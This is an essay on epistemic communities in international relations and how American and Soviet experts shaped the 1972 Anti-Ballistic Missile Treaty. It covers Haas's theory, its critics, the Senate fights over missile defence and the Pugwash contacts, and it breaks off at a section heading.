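# Epistemic communities and arms control between great powers

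## What is an epistemic community, and when can it shape relations between states?

An epistemic community is a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect and standards of evidence, and who want governments to base policy on what they know. Its members may be atmospheric chemists, economists, physicists or military strategists. Political scientists took up the term around 1990 to fill a gap in their theories of cooperation between states. Most of those theories take a government's goals as given and explain how it bargains for them. They explain less when a government does not know what it wants, because the problem is new or technical, and turns to specialists to find out.

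Arms control between great powers is a hard case for any theory of cooperation, because each side has reason to suspect the other of cheating and would have to rely on its weapons if that happened. Yet rivals have sometimes limited their own weapons. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each gave up most of their freedom to build defences against the other's nuclear missiles. One explanation for such agreements is that experts changed what leaders took their countries' interests to be, and the political scientist Emanuel Adler argued this about the ABM Treaty. There is now similar hope for artificial intelligence, where experts in the United States and China are trying to persuade their governments to cooperate on safety. Some want to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones, a strategy known as differential technological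 development.

Arms control means agreed or reciprocal limits on weapons, intended to make war less likely or less destructive. It usually leaves weapons in existence, sometimes in large numbers. Disarmament means getting rid of weapons altogether. Around 1960, arms control partly replaced disarmament as the goal of nuclear diplomacy. Someone who thinks nuclear weapons prevent war can consistently favour arms control and oppose disarmament.

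Track II dialogue is unofficial policy talk between people from rival countries, typically academics, scientists and retired officials, who can try out ideas without committing a government. It is usually called Track 1.5 when some serving officials join in. Technocratic arms control is arms control whose terms technical experts design and justify, with political parties and mass movements playing little part. Giving up a missile because of mass protests is therefore arms control, but not technocratic arms control.

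### Haas's definition

The definition that most scholars use comes from the political scientist Peter Haas (1992), in *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination*, the introduction to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. An epistemic community, for Haas, is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy there. Its members have four things in common:

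1. Principled beliefs, meaning values that give them a reason to act in public life.
2. Causal beliefs, meaning an account of what produces the problems in their field, from which they work out which policies would lead to which results.
3. Notions of validity, meaning criteria, set within the group, for weighing evidence and accepting claims.
4. A policy enterprise, meaning a set of practices directed at particular problems, presumably because members think that human welfare will gain.

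The members need not be natural scientists, live in different countries or meet formally. In practice Haas has small groups in mind. The special issue covers experts on whaling, the ozone layer, food aid, trade in services, banking regulation and nuclear arms control.

An epistemic community must have all four features, which rules out most of the groups that compete for a government's attention. Haas sorts these groups roughly as follows (advocacy networks belong with what he calls social movements).

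| Group | Shared principled beliefs | Shared causal beliefs | Agreed body of knowledge | Common interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic community | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Profession or discipline | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lobby or advocacy network | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Government department | No | No | No | No |

Economists are a profession, not an epistemic community, because they share methods and much knowledge but don't all share values about how to use it. Keynesian economists could form an epistemic community, since they want governments to manage demand and have a theory of why that works. Epistemic communities also differ from government departments, which work largely to preserve their missions and budgets. Members of an epistemic community may well work in a department, but Haas expects their beliefs to influence them more than the department's interests do. He points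 to atmospheric scientists employed by industry who stood by their findings on the ozone layer even though those findings conflicted with their company's immediate economic needs.

An advocacy network has shared convictions but lacks the professional knowledge of an epistemic community. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, gives the example of campaigners for a free Tibet, who act from a moral imperative, though they may take advice from human rights lawyers who do form an epistemic community. Haas distinguishes epistemic communities from lobbies by how they would respond to evidence that undermined their causal beliefs. Members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate, while a lobby would carry on.

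That test is demanding and hard to apply to nuclear weapons. Nobody has observed a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed powers, so strategists' beliefs about what would start or prevent one are seldom proved wrong. Cross reports that Adler accepted that the knowledge of nuclear arms controllers was imaginary in this sense, though policymakers treated it as proven.

### From uncertainty to institutions

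Haas describes a simple causal logic that begins with uncertainty. Leaders face this uncertainty when the success of their policy depends on what other states choose, and when an action has many consequences that they can only partly estimate. Haas's examples are strategies for averting nuclear destruction and the suspected damage to the ozone layer, which is invisible and lies seven to fifteen miles above the earth. Leaders can often list the possible outcomes but not say how likely each one is. They do not always notice how little they understand, and may not seek help until there is a crisis. Experts' own findings sometimes cause that crisis when newspapers report them.

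Uncertainty then creates a demand for interpretation, meaning an account of how some process works and what an intervention would do to it. Politicians lack this even when they have raw data, such as a count of the other side's missiles, and can make their own guesses about its intentions. Haas adds a political reason for the demand. After a shock, leaders may no longer know who their allies are or which course will keep them in office, and the routines of their ministries may have broken down, so they cannot rely on calculation or habit to decide what to do.

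Experts meet the demand for advice by explaining causes, showing how one issue affects another, drafting policies and helping a government work out its own interest. The theory depends most on the last of these. For example, experts might persuade a leader who believed missile defences would make the country safer that the defences would set off a larger missile build-up on the other side. The leader still wants to make the country safer, but now sees missile defences as against its interest. Experts also influence the choice by ruling options out, since a leader with limited time will consider only a few.

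Leaders may also consult experts because they want backing for a policy they have already chosen, or someone to blame if it fails. Haas grants this, but replies that a community consulted for these reasons may still move policy towards goals the leaders did not intend. He does not estimate how often that happens. The frequency matters a great deal for weapons policy, because governments choose which experts can see secret information.

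Because advice alone is easy to forget, a community has lasting influence only if its members take posts in ministries, regulatory agencies, advisory bodies and international secretariats, where they write background papers and brief diplomats. The final step is to create institutions, such as treaties, standing commissions and regular review meetings, that embody the experts' beliefs. Haas expects these to sustain cooperation even after the distribution of power that once supported it has changed. *Epistemic Communities, World Order, and the Creation of a Reflective Research Program* (Adler and Haas, 1992), the closing essay of the same special issue, describes this sequence in evolutionary terms. Communities produce new policies, carry them across borders and help governments select them, and their influence persists mainly through the institutions they helped create.

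Ideas can cross borders through experts, who read each other's journals, meet at conferences and may in time form a single transnational community. A government that has adopted an idea from its own experts may also press it on another government, so ideas can pass between rivals that do not share a community. Haas treats the American and Soviet arms control specialists as national groups, each mainly trying to influence its own government, though he thinks a community with members in many countries will usually have more sustained influence.

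This sequence does not guarantee cooperation. Haas cites negotiations over international commodity agreements, which collapsed when new shared knowledge indicated that cooperation would bring no joint gains. Experts in different countries may also disagree. In *Epistemic Communities*, the political scientist Claire Dunlop (2011) describes her studies of growth hormones in farming. She found that European and American communities interpreted the same scientific evidence differently, and that policymakers on each side used these interpretations to justify adopting different policies.

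### How to detect influence

Experts can be present when a decision is made without influencing it. To show influence, a researcher first has to identify the community's members, for instance from names that recur on delegate lists or from the bylines of background reports. The researcher can then reconstruct their beliefs from early publications, testimony to legislatures, speeches, memoirs and interviews. Early publications are especially useful because they show what the experts thought before a government asked them. If the members use formal models, the researcher can check whether the models share the same variables and equations. The next steps are to trace the members' contacts with decision makers at several dates, look for credible alternatives that were dropped because of the experts, and compare the experts' influence with other explanations of the same decisions.

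Haas also wants researchers to compare countries or organisations where a community was active with those where it was not, and to compare policy before, during and after the community's activity. If policy changes in the same way at the same time in countries without active experts, the experts were probably not the cause.

The scheme suits pollution or banking, where dozens of governments face a similar problem. There are few great powers, and a treaty between two of them has no control group. Studies of arms control therefore rely heavily on the timing of events within each country and on counterfactuals. Historians can argue at length about what a government would have signed if the community's members had never written anything.

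### Power and domestic politics

Some theories explain an agreement by power, meaning what the strongest states want and can obtain. Others explain it by domestic politics, meaning the industries, ministries and voters whose support a leader needs. Haas accepts that both limit what a government can agree to, but argues that they leave it many options. A powerful state with a contented governing coalition could sign many different treaties, so a scholar who wants to explain why it signed a particular one has to know how its leaders understood the problem. Haas assumes that governments try to reduce uncertainty as well as to gain power and wealth.

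The three kinds of theory also give different predictions about when an agreement will weaken. An agreement held together by power alone should weaken as power shifts. One that rested on a domestic coalition should be in danger when the coalition loses office. On Haas's account, an agreement can survive either change for a time, because officials keep reasoning in the terms the experts taught them.

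Haas concedes that although expert networks influence the form of specific policies, the extent to which states behave as the networks would like "remains strongly conditioned by the distribution of power internationally". The older studies he reviews found that scientists had small, temporary effects on American regulation, and that governments were no more willing to give up autonomy in technical fields than in security.

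Haas concludes from one case in the special issue that experts could agree only in areas removed from political conflict. In *A World Economy Restored*, Ikenberry (1992) studied how Britain and the United States designed the economic order after the Second World War. The first talks, on trade, deadlocked. The US State Department wanted free trade, while the British cabinet, worried about unemployment, was considering keeping its system of trade preferences within the empire. Treasury officials from both countries then moved the discussion to money, a less contentious subject on which British and American Keynesian economists already partly agreed. The result was the Bretton Woods agreement of 1944.

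Ikenberry's own account differs a little and is more useful for thinking about weapons. He finds that American power and interests are probably enough to explain why the postwar economy was open, but not why it also left governments room to pursue full employment at home. He attributes that room to the economists. The choice of a quieter subject gave them an opening, but in his view they succeeded because their ideas gave politicians a middle position around which to build new coalitions when the war had discredited the old arrangements. He doubts that they were fully an epistemic community, because policymakers such as the US Treasury Secretary, Henry Morgenthau, had brought them into government, the group formed during the negotiations, and its members shared a general outlook more than a set of scientific propositions.

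No part of arms control is quite as removed from political attention as postwar monetary policy was. Limits on weapons affect the survival of the state, so Haas's account suggests that experts should have the most influence over the details and the least over whether to negotiate at all. Ikenberry's account allows them more influence, provided that leaders are already unhappy with the existing policy and can use the experts' idea to satisfy people who disagree with one another.

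Cross has collected later studies that add to the list of favourable conditions. Experts persuade more easily when they reach all the top decision makers, enter early enough to set the terms of debate, have goals that fit the norms of existing institutions, and can use respected quantitative data about a natural system. Arms control only partly meets the last condition because it also depends on human behaviour. Physicists can calculate the yield of a warhead, but not how a frightened government would respond to a new missile. Much of this later work concerns European economic and environmental policy, so its lessons may not apply to rivals who plan for war with each other.

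### Objections and revisions

The theory risks being circular. If a scholar picks a successful agreement, finds experts who favoured it and credits them with the result, every success will confirm the theory. Existing research gives grounds for this concern. Dunlop counted 638 works from 54 disciplines that cited Haas's introduction, and found that few identified a community by its four shared features. Most used the term loosely for any group of experts giving advice. Cross notes that the research has been mostly single case studies.

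Ikenberry avoids this circularity by saying in advance what would count against expert influence. His argument would fail, he writes, if British and American leaders already had well-developed plans and merely called in like-minded specialists to refine them, or if they would have reached roughly the same settlement without the specialists. Any claim about expert influence on arms control should face the same two tests. Dunlop proposes judging experts by what decision makers learned from them rather than by whether a treaty follows, because international coordination is the most that experts can achieve and their effect on it is usually indirect. Researchers can look for this learning in failed negotiations as well as successful ones. Her approach also removes the circularity, but it doesn't show whether experts changed a decision, since a minister may learn a great deal from them and still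 vote the other way.

In *Challenging Conventional Explanations of International Cooperation* (1992), the negotiation scholar James Sebenius objected that Haas and his colleagues had practically no theory of bargaining, although bargaining is how an epistemic community gets its way. He proposed seeing such communities as natural coalitions of "believers" whose main interest is in growing until they are large enough to win. Their activity changes the perceived zone of possible agreement, the range of deals that every party thinks better than no deal. Suppose one government comes to believe that an unrestricted arms race would leave it worse off than it had thought. Treaties it would once have refused become acceptable, even though neither side's weapons have changed.

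Sebenius's argument is a useful addition to Haas's more than an attack on it. It explains how a belief leads to a signed agreement, and why two governments can agree that a deal is possible and still fight over who gives up more. Sebenius also credits Haas's approach with taking perceptions and learning seriously. But experts put their authority at risk if they behave like any other coalition and trade away parts of their case to win allies. That authority rests on the belief that they would change their advice if the evidence changed, and an expert who has promised support to a ministry or a party has a reason not to.

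Cross made the most thorough revision. Cross asks how strong an epistemic community is, whereas earlier scholars had tended to ask whether one existed. The hypothesis is that a community's strength depends largely on its internal cohesion. The signs of cohesion are competitive selection and common training, frequent and informal meetings, shared professional norms, and a common culture that makes members identify with one another. Researchers can look for these signs before they know whether the group succeeded, which makes the hypothesis easier to test than a general claim that knowledge matters. Cross also thinks that uncertainty is normal in international politics and that communities therefore work between crises as well as after them.

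Cross's revision also widens the membership of epistemic communities. Haas never restricted the idea to scientists, but most later research did. Cross includes diplomats, judges, defence experts and senior military officers, arguing that professional judgement, when society recognises it, is as persuasive as laboratory science. This wider membership also helps Cross answer Ronald Krebs, who argued that leaders consult experts on technical details but seldom on the basic questions of international politics. Cross replies that many experts already work in government and have no difficulty getting a hearing.

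The main military example is the committee of three-star generals and admirals representing EU member states. In interviews in 2009, they told Cross that they reached consensus on military advice easily. When their capitals sent rigid instructions, senior EU officers often stayed away from the meeting and had a deputy read the instructions out, rather than break a consensus in person. But these officers serve allied or friendly governments, had similar training and meet constantly. American and Soviet officers had none of these advantages, and rival governments can decide which of their experts may travel and what they may discuss. If Cross is right about cohesion, a community that spans two rivals will usually be weaker than one that works within either of them.

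A cohesive community can also be wrong. Experts who train together, meet often and take the same position in public will persuade more people, even when they are mistaken. Haas acknowledges this, and intends the approach to explain the political influence of a consensus without claiming that the consensus is true.

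## How did American experts turn a theory of stable deterrence into the 1972 missile defence treaty?

Adler (1992), in *The Emergence of Cooperation*, part of the special issue that Haas introduced, traces the ABM Treaty to a consensus that American strategists and scientists reached around 1960: two nuclear powers are safer when neither can protect its cities. Adler follows the idea through five stages, using the same evolutionary terms as Adler and Haas's joint essay. Rival ideas about nuclear weapons compete, a group of experts develops one of them into a theory with proposals attached, and political leaders select it. The idea then spreads to the other country, and finally both governments change their behaviour.

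Americans worked out the theory, and their government made it the basis for negotiation. Soviet experts and officials took it up later, partly through unofficial meetings such as the Pugwash conferences of scientists.

### Why a defence could make war more likely

Strategic stability is a condition in which neither side gains by striking first or by building more weapons. The economist Thomas Schelling explained the reasoning behind it in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (1960), an essay in the *Arms Control* special issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. He took deterrence as the foundation of American security and asked how to improve it. A country deters attack by being able to hit back. If its bombers stand on a few open airfields, a surprise attack could destroy them, so in a crisis its leaders will feel pressure to use them early.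 The other side knows this and feels pressure to move first. Schelling proposed making each side's retaliatory forces harder to destroy, and he thought the two enemies could cooperate on this without trusting each other.

Under the theory of stable deterrence, a missile that can hit only cities is in one way less dangerous than an accurate one, because it gives nobody a reason to strike first. The theory also implies that a defence against missiles may be dangerous, even though it sounds harmless.

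An example shows why. Suppose countries A and B each have 1,000 single-warhead missiles, and a first strike with all 1,000 would destroy 900 of the other side's. Without defences, whoever struck first would still face 100 warheads, enough to ruin its largest cities, so neither strikes. Now suppose A builds a defence that can stop 100 warheads.

| What B does | Warheads launched | Stopped by A's defence | Reaching A |
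|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks first with its whole force | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
| Retaliates after A's first strike | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The defence stops all of B's retaliation if A attacks first, but is nearly useless to A if B does. A is therefore tempted to strike first in a crisis, and B, knowing this, has a reason to fire its missiles before it loses them. B also has a reason to build more missiles. With 100 more, it would have 200 left after A's attack, and 100 of their warheads would get through. A would then be as exposed as it was before it paid for the defence, unless it bought another 100 interceptors.

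The example assumes a devastating first strike and interceptors that never miss. It also leaves out missile submarines, which neither side could reliably find. A country with hundreds of missiles at sea has little to fear from a small defence, so opponents of missile defence had to base their case on what a small system might grow into. The effect of a defence also depends on what it protects. Interceptors around missile silos help a country's missiles survive, which strengthens its ability to retaliate. Schelling's *Daedalus* essay allowed for this, and the distinction became important in 1969.

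Jerome Wiesner, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argued in the same issue of Daedalus that an effective missile defence would unbalance mutual deterrence. If one looked possible, he wrote, agreements "should explicitly prohibit the development and deployment of such systems". He also gave a numerical example in which each side keeps 200 missiles in hardened shelters. To have a 90 per cent chance of cutting that force to 10, an attacker would need about 1,000 missiles, each with an even chance of landing within a mile of its target. Inspectors would easily notice a secret build-up on that scale, so Wiesner thought a treaty could start with modest inspection. He warned readers to treat such calculations with suspicion, because the answer depends heavily on missile accuracy, which is hard to know and changes as missiles improve.

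### The experts and their rivals

American thinking about the bomb had divided by 1946. That year the strategist Bernard Brodie wrote that the chief purpose of armed forces must now be to avert wars, while William Borden wrote that a country could win a nuclear war, and expected attacks on military targets and active defences. Adler traces the two expert communities that most influenced nuclear policy to these positions. One came to favour stable mutual deterrence through arms control, while the other sought superiority, meaning enough accurate weapons, and if possible defences, to fight a nuclear war and come out ahead. Campaigners for complete disarmament and for world government had less influence on policy but sometimes helped the arms controllers.

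The arms controllers came from several places, including the RAND Corporation, which did research under contract to the US Air Force. There, the logician Albert Wohlstetter had studied how easily a surprise attack could destroy American bombers and, later, missiles. His paper *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959) argued that owning nuclear weapons did not guarantee deterrence, because enough of them had to survive an attack. Schelling later said the paper had profoundly influenced him.

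Another group was the scientists who advised the president. Many had worked in the wartime radar and atomic bomb laboratories and then in summer studies for the military. One of these studies, Project Charles, recruited twenty or more physicists from MIT and concluded that the United States could defend itself against Soviet bombers and should start promptly. In 1957, however, Wiesner was staff director of the Gaither Committee, which advised President Eisenhower on defence against nuclear attack, and the work convinced him that no defence, however large, could prevent an enormous loss of life in a nuclear war while the Soviet Union was ready to match American efforts. Eisenhower said of such a war that "there just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets".

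The Gaither report also made surprise attack an official worry. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume III*, a US State Department account of the period, describes long discussions in the National Security Council in early 1958, after which Eisenhower asked the Defense Department how to make the bomber force less vulnerable. Later that year, American and Soviet delegations and their allies met in Geneva for the Surprise Attack Conference. (A separate meeting of experts there that summer had dealt with monitoring a ban on nuclear tests.) Wohlstetter advised the American delegation, and the chemist George Kistiakowsky chaired an interagency group that helped prepare for the talks.

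The conference ended without agreement, although Western delegates had often said they expected to convince the other side by logical argument. Wiesner complained that the Americans had gone without adequate technical preparation or a definite national position. But preparing for the talks had made physicists and strategists both work on how two enemies could each reduce the other's fear of a sudden attack. Schelling wrote in 1960 that thinking on arms control had changed widely "in the last year or so", and gave much of the credit to the official interest in surprise attack.

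Most of the people who produced the *Daedalus* issue that autumn came from Harvard and MIT. Discussion groups around Boston had been meeting for two years and had found almost nothing to read on the subject. Gerald Holton, the journal's editor, wrote that nobody could have assembled papers of that range and quality a year earlier. On 20 and 21 May 1960, most of the authors met privately with about forty other specialists to debate the drafts. Holton chose American contributors partly because any treaty would have to satisfy the government's advisers and the US Senate. An expanded book edition followed in 1961, and its first printing of 20,000 copies sold out.

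Contributors disagreed on many points. The psychoanalyst Erich Fromm argued for unilateral disarmament, and Edward Teller and Herman Kahn, neither of whom fits easily among the arms controllers, also wrote essays. Adler describes the community as a collection of factions with common ground against their rivals. Cross's hypothesis would favour a more close-knit group, but Adler's description suggests that agreement on a few propositions may be enough if policy depends on them.

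### How they moved the government

The experts used five strategies to get their ideas adopted, probably without planning them as a set.

1. They framed arms control as a part of defence policy. Schelling presented it as military cooperation with an enemy that would improve America's own position. He hoped that it might win over the armed services, and he admitted that it could cost more money than it saved.
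2. They offered politicians a usable middle option between disarmament and an unlimited arms race. Wiesner still hoped to abolish nuclear weapons and saw a stable force of a few hundred missiles as a stage on the way. Schelling doubted that disarmament was the right end point. Both could support the same limits. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, finds that successful agreements have usually served several purposes at once, and that supporters of the ABM Treaty used it to advance disarmament, stability and American advantage.
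3. They took jobs in government, or saw their colleagues take them. President Kennedy made Wiesner his science adviser in 1961, and Robert McNamara, the new Secretary of Defense, hired analysts from RAND. Two participants in the May 1960 conference, Paul Nitze and Harold Brown, later sat on the delegation that negotiated the ABM Treaty. Henry Kissinger, who had helped to plan the *Daedalus* issue, oversaw the negotiations as President Nixon's national security adviser.
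4. They helped to create an agency with a stake in the idea. Senator Hubert Humphrey, who had written for *Daedalus* on how the government should organise itself for arms control, championed the law that set up the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961. Its first director, William Foster, had led the American delegation to the Surprise Attack Conference. Such an agency has its own reasons to keep arguing for negotiations when a president's attention is elsewhere.
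5. They went to Congress and the public when the government decided against them, as it did over missile defence.

Timing helped. According to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, a recent reassessment of Schelling's ideas, his short book with Morton Halperin, *Strategy and Arms Control*, reached many members of the Kennedy administration within weeks of the inauguration. Several of them had come from RAND or the universities around Boston, so they would have known the argument already.

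Experts' access to government did not always promote stability. In July 1961, during the crisis over West Berlin, Kennedy read a memo in which Schelling recommended that any use of nuclear weapons should aim to frighten the Soviet leadership into backing down, with the military value of the targets secondary. The options included a demonstration strike on Soviet territory. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* points out that this advice, which exploits the risk of escalation, conflicts with the aim of reducing that risk. John McNaughton, a friend of Schelling's who became an assistant secretary of defense, later applied the same thinking about coercion to the bombing of North Vietnam.

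The hotline was an early and easy success. In 1960 Schelling had urged the two governments to settle in advance who would contact whom after an accident or a false alarm, and how each might reassure the other. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link. The link limited no weapons and threatened no military budget, so it is weak evidence that experts could persuade a government to give up something it wanted. But both governments had accepted part of the experts' diagnosis, that misunderstanding alone might start a war.

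### McNamara and the fight over missile defence

Missile defence was a harder test, because the armed forces wanted it and most people assume that a government should defend its cities if it can. Many senior officers thought the new theories odd. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, whom Adler quotes, explains what bothered them. If vulnerable American forces endangered the Soviet Union by making Americans quicker to fire, then vulnerable Soviet forces endangered the United States. It seemed to follow that perhaps the United States should not aim at Soviet missiles and should leave its cities undefended even if a defence became feasible.

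In 1962 McNamara publicly favoured aiming at military targets and sparing cities, a position closer to the rival camp's view than to stable deterrence. The Air Force used that doctrine to justify asking for more missiles, and over the next few years he turned to a different standard, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a Soviet attack. That standard put a limit on how large a force needed to be. He also came to believe that each side's deployments provoked the other's, which he called an action-reaction phenomenon.

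In November 1964 the Soviet Union paraded what looked like an anti-missile system, known in the West as Galosh, and pressure grew for an American one. The month before, Wiesner and the physicist Herbert York, a former head of Pentagon research, had published an article in *Scientific American* arguing that the problem of declining security in the arms race had no technical solution. Nitze, then Secretary of the Navy, called the article "outrageous, an incitement, an example of dirty pool". McNamara arranged for President Johnson to meet past and present science advisers and heads of Pentagon research in January 1967. Johnson asked whether a defence against a Soviet attack would work and whether he should deploy one, and they advised against deployment.

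The experts had persuaded McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, but with an election approaching and the Joint Chiefs of Staff in favour, Johnson went ahead with a smaller system. In September 1967 McNamara announced that the United States would build a light defence, later named Sentinel, against a possible Chinese attack. He spent most of the speech arguing against trying to stop a Soviet one, and warned of the "mad momentum" of nuclear weapons. Sentinel was to have fifteen sites in the continental United States and one each in Alaska and Hawaii.

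They then turned to Congress, at first without much success. On 24 June 1968 Senator John Sherman Cooper tried to delay spending on the system's construction by a year. He lost by 34 votes to 52, according to *90th Congress > Senate > Vote 469* in Voteview's database of roll calls. Opposition grew once the Army began choosing sites near large cities. People in the suburbs of Boston, Chicago and Seattle did not want nuclear-armed interceptors nearby, and local scientists spoke at their meetings and briefed their representatives.

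Nixon took office in January 1969 and replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which used the same components mainly to protect Minuteman missile silos. This was a clever answer to the critics, because defending missiles is much easier to reconcile with the theory of stability than defending cities. The experts now disagreed in public. Wohlstetter testified for Safeguard, and Donald Brennan, who had edited the 1960 *Daedalus* issue with Holton, had become a leading advocate of defending the population. Opponents replied that Safeguard could not protect the silos because its radars were too easy to destroy, and that the government could later expand the system to cover cities.

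The opponents were far more numerous. Kahn, who supported missile defence, estimated that about 90 per cent of the scientists who spoke publicly on defence or advised the government part-time were against it. His figure was only a guess, made while complaining that the debate was one-sided. Wiesner and the lawyer Abram Chayes edited a book against deployment, and supporters published one in reply. The political scientist Michael Brenner, whom Adler quotes, thought that expert witnesses also changed the quality of the hearings. They separated questions that science could settle from matters of judgement, which weakened the government's habit of equating more arms with more security.

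On 6 August 1969 the Senate voted on an amendment by Senator Margaret Chase Smith to stop all work on Safeguard while allowing research on other systems. Voteview records a 50–50 tie, which was enough to defeat it. Time's *Moving Ahead, Nixon Style* reported that Vice President Spiro Agnew then added an unnecessary vote against, making it 50 to 51. A second amendment, from Cooper and Senator Philip Hart, would have barred deployment and permitted research away from the planned sites. It failed 49 to 51.

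Opposition had risen from 34 votes to 50 in little more than a year, and expert argument was only one of the reasons. A new Senate had taken office, Democrats no longer had to defend their own president's programme, and the Vietnam War had made many members doubt the Pentagon. The opponents had also found arguments that a cautious politician could accept without believing that undefended cities keep the peace. Senator Edmund Muskie, for example, backed the Cooper-Hart amendment in a statement in the Congressional Record, arguing that a credible defence might one day be possible but that the country would regret the costs of deploying one prematurely.

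The government won the vote and kept Safeguard's funding, but the Senate was so evenly divided that the government had little hope of winning approval for a nationwide system. The roll calls are consistent with both sides' accounts of how the treaty came about. Supporters of Safeguard could say that the narrow victory had given Nixon something to trade with the Soviet Union, and after the treaty Deputy Secretary of Defense Kenneth Rush called the system a "catalyst" for the agreement. Opponents could say that their resistance had given the government a reason to trade the system away.

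Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow in May 1972. It banned nationwide defences and allowed each country two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors at each. In the example of A and B, 100 interceptors protected the whole country and were enough to cancel B's retaliation. The treaty's sites, however, could cover only small areas, and each side had many more than 100 missiles that could survive an attack. An accompanying interim agreement froze the number of missile launchers. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, notes that the two agreements fitted Schelling's theory well, because the interim agreement made a disarming first strike very difficult and the ABM Treaty left both countries open to retaliation.

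The Senate approved the treaty on 3 August 1972 by 88 votes to 2, according to the U.S. Army's *Senate ratifies ABM Treaty*. The two dissenters called it immoral to give up an available means of defending the population. Supporters presented the treaty as a first step towards ending the "mad momentum" of the arms race, a phrase McNamara had used five years earlier in his speech announcing Sentinel.

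### An imaginary science

Adler's explanation for this success holds whether or not the experts were right. The knowledge behind nuclear strategy was imaginary, in the sense already described, so leaders could form expectations about a nuclear war only from models. The group with the most convincing models could therefore shape those expectations.

Parts of a model could become true once both governments acted on it. If each side believes that undefended cities help to prevent war, it will leave its own cities undefended, protect its missiles and treat a new defence on the other side as preparation for attack. A new defence then becomes dangerous because the other side will respond by building missiles. Schelling saw a similar effect in the tradition of not using nuclear weapons. He told a congressional committee in 1969 that expectations of non-use were "somewhat self confirming" and that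 the tradition grew stronger every year.

Belief can make a theory true only in the parts that are about expectations. It will not make an interceptor hit a warhead, and it cannot show that stability kept the peace. Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, observes that any theory of how to make war less likely must rest on a theory of what causes war. The experts of 1960 explained war mainly by military technology and the fear of surprise. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* objects that they relied on a mistaken view of 1914, in which mobilisation timetables forced war on unwilling governments. Most historians now see deliberate political choices. Wilson (2019), in *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, traces the idea of stability to Schelling's economics and disputes the common belief that it was inherent in the logic of deterrence.

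The treaty's main target also poses a problem. If nuclear weapons deter as strongly as many strategists believed, a defence that let some missiles through would hardly weaken deterrence. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* notes that few American experts expected Galosh to work, and suggests that the United States might have done better to let the Soviet Union waste money on it. Defenders of the treaty can reply that military planners assume the worst about the other side's weapons and would have built more missiles whether Galosh worked or not. This is plausible, but it makes the danger depend on how planners think, which the experts had been trying to change.

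Events after 1972 gave little support to the idea that defences were a main cause of the missile race and that banning them would slow it. Both governments accepted limits on the number of launchers but then spent heavily on better missiles, including more accurate ones, which make a first strike more tempting. By 1985, Cameron recounts, Schelling was complaining that arms control had "gone off the tracks" because negotiators argued over numbers and neglected warheads per missile, accuracy and speed of delivery.

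## Did the experts cause the treaty, or would it have been signed without them?

Even after the experts won the argument in Washington, a treaty needed Soviet agreement. In the mid-1960s the Soviet government was building the Galosh missile defence system around Moscow and saw no harm in it. In 1970 its negotiators accepted the principle of very low limits on missile defences as soon as the Americans proposed it. *The emergence of cooperation* explains this change largely by diffusion, the spread of an idea from one country's experts to another's experts and government.

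The fullest account of how the idea spread comes from the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces*, a 1999 history of the scientists, doctors and campaigners who worked across the Cold War divide. The claim is that events followed in four steps:

1. American scientists came to believe that missile defences would feed the arms race and make crises more dangerous.
2. They persuaded influential Soviet scientists of this, at the Pugwash conferences and in smaller meetings around them.
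3. The Soviet scientists took the argument to their country's leaders.
4. The leaders agreed to limit missile defences because they accepted the argument, at least in part.

American records leave no doubt that many American scientists held this view. The evidence gets thinner as the story approaches the Kremlin.

### Persuading Soviet scientists

When the Pugwash conferences began in 1957, Soviet and American scientists had almost no other way to discuss nuclear weapons. At the conference in Udaipur, India, in January 1964, Jack Ruina, a former director of the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, and Murray Gell-Mann, a leading theoretical physicist, presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race. According to the physicist Frank von Hippel's *Arms Control Physics*, American scientists told Soviet ones that year that a determined enemy could defeat any missile defence, that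 deploying one would set off a race between defence and offence, and that the two countries should therefore limit defences by treaty.

Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, headed the Soviet Pugwash group. Accounts of his views differ, but they suggest that he was deeply sceptical in January 1964 and more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings. Two Americans who met him before and after the change thought the meetings had caused it. The argument that the weapon encouraged striking first was a strange one for a Soviet audience, because Soviet military planners still intended to strike first if an American attack looked imminent, and so had little reason to worry about such a weapon.

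Evangelista thinks the smaller meetings mattered a great deal, because they gave the Americans several chances to make their case. One regular forum was the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group, a bilateral offshoot of Pugwash. The participants also got to know each other. Time reported that at the 1969 conference in the Black Sea resort of Sochi, Millionshchikov played Frisbee with Marshall Shulman, a Columbia University specialist on Russia.

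In 1983, after President Reagan called for a new missile defence programme, a committee of Soviet scientists wrote to ask whether their American colleagues had changed their minds about missile defence. According to von Hippel (2013), the letter gave Americans much of the credit for persuading leading Soviet physicists, towards the end of the 1960s, that missile defences were futile and counterproductive. The committee wanted allies against Reagan's programme, so it had a reason to flatter the Americans. But it was also admitting that Soviet scientists had learned something important from the other side, which was not an obvious thing to make up.

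Some Soviets might have turned against missile defence without Pugwash. American journals published many arguments against it, and a few Soviet citizens came to oppose it by reading them and thinking about the technology. Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb who was not part of the Pugwash group, wrote to the party leadership in July 1967 to support the American proposal to limit defences. Evangelista suggests that such people were unusually independent. The arguments in the journals were also based on American interests, whereas a trusted colleague could explain in person why limits would suit the Soviet Union. Pugwash probably persuaded some people whom reading alone would have persuaded later or not at all.

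### Reaching the leadership

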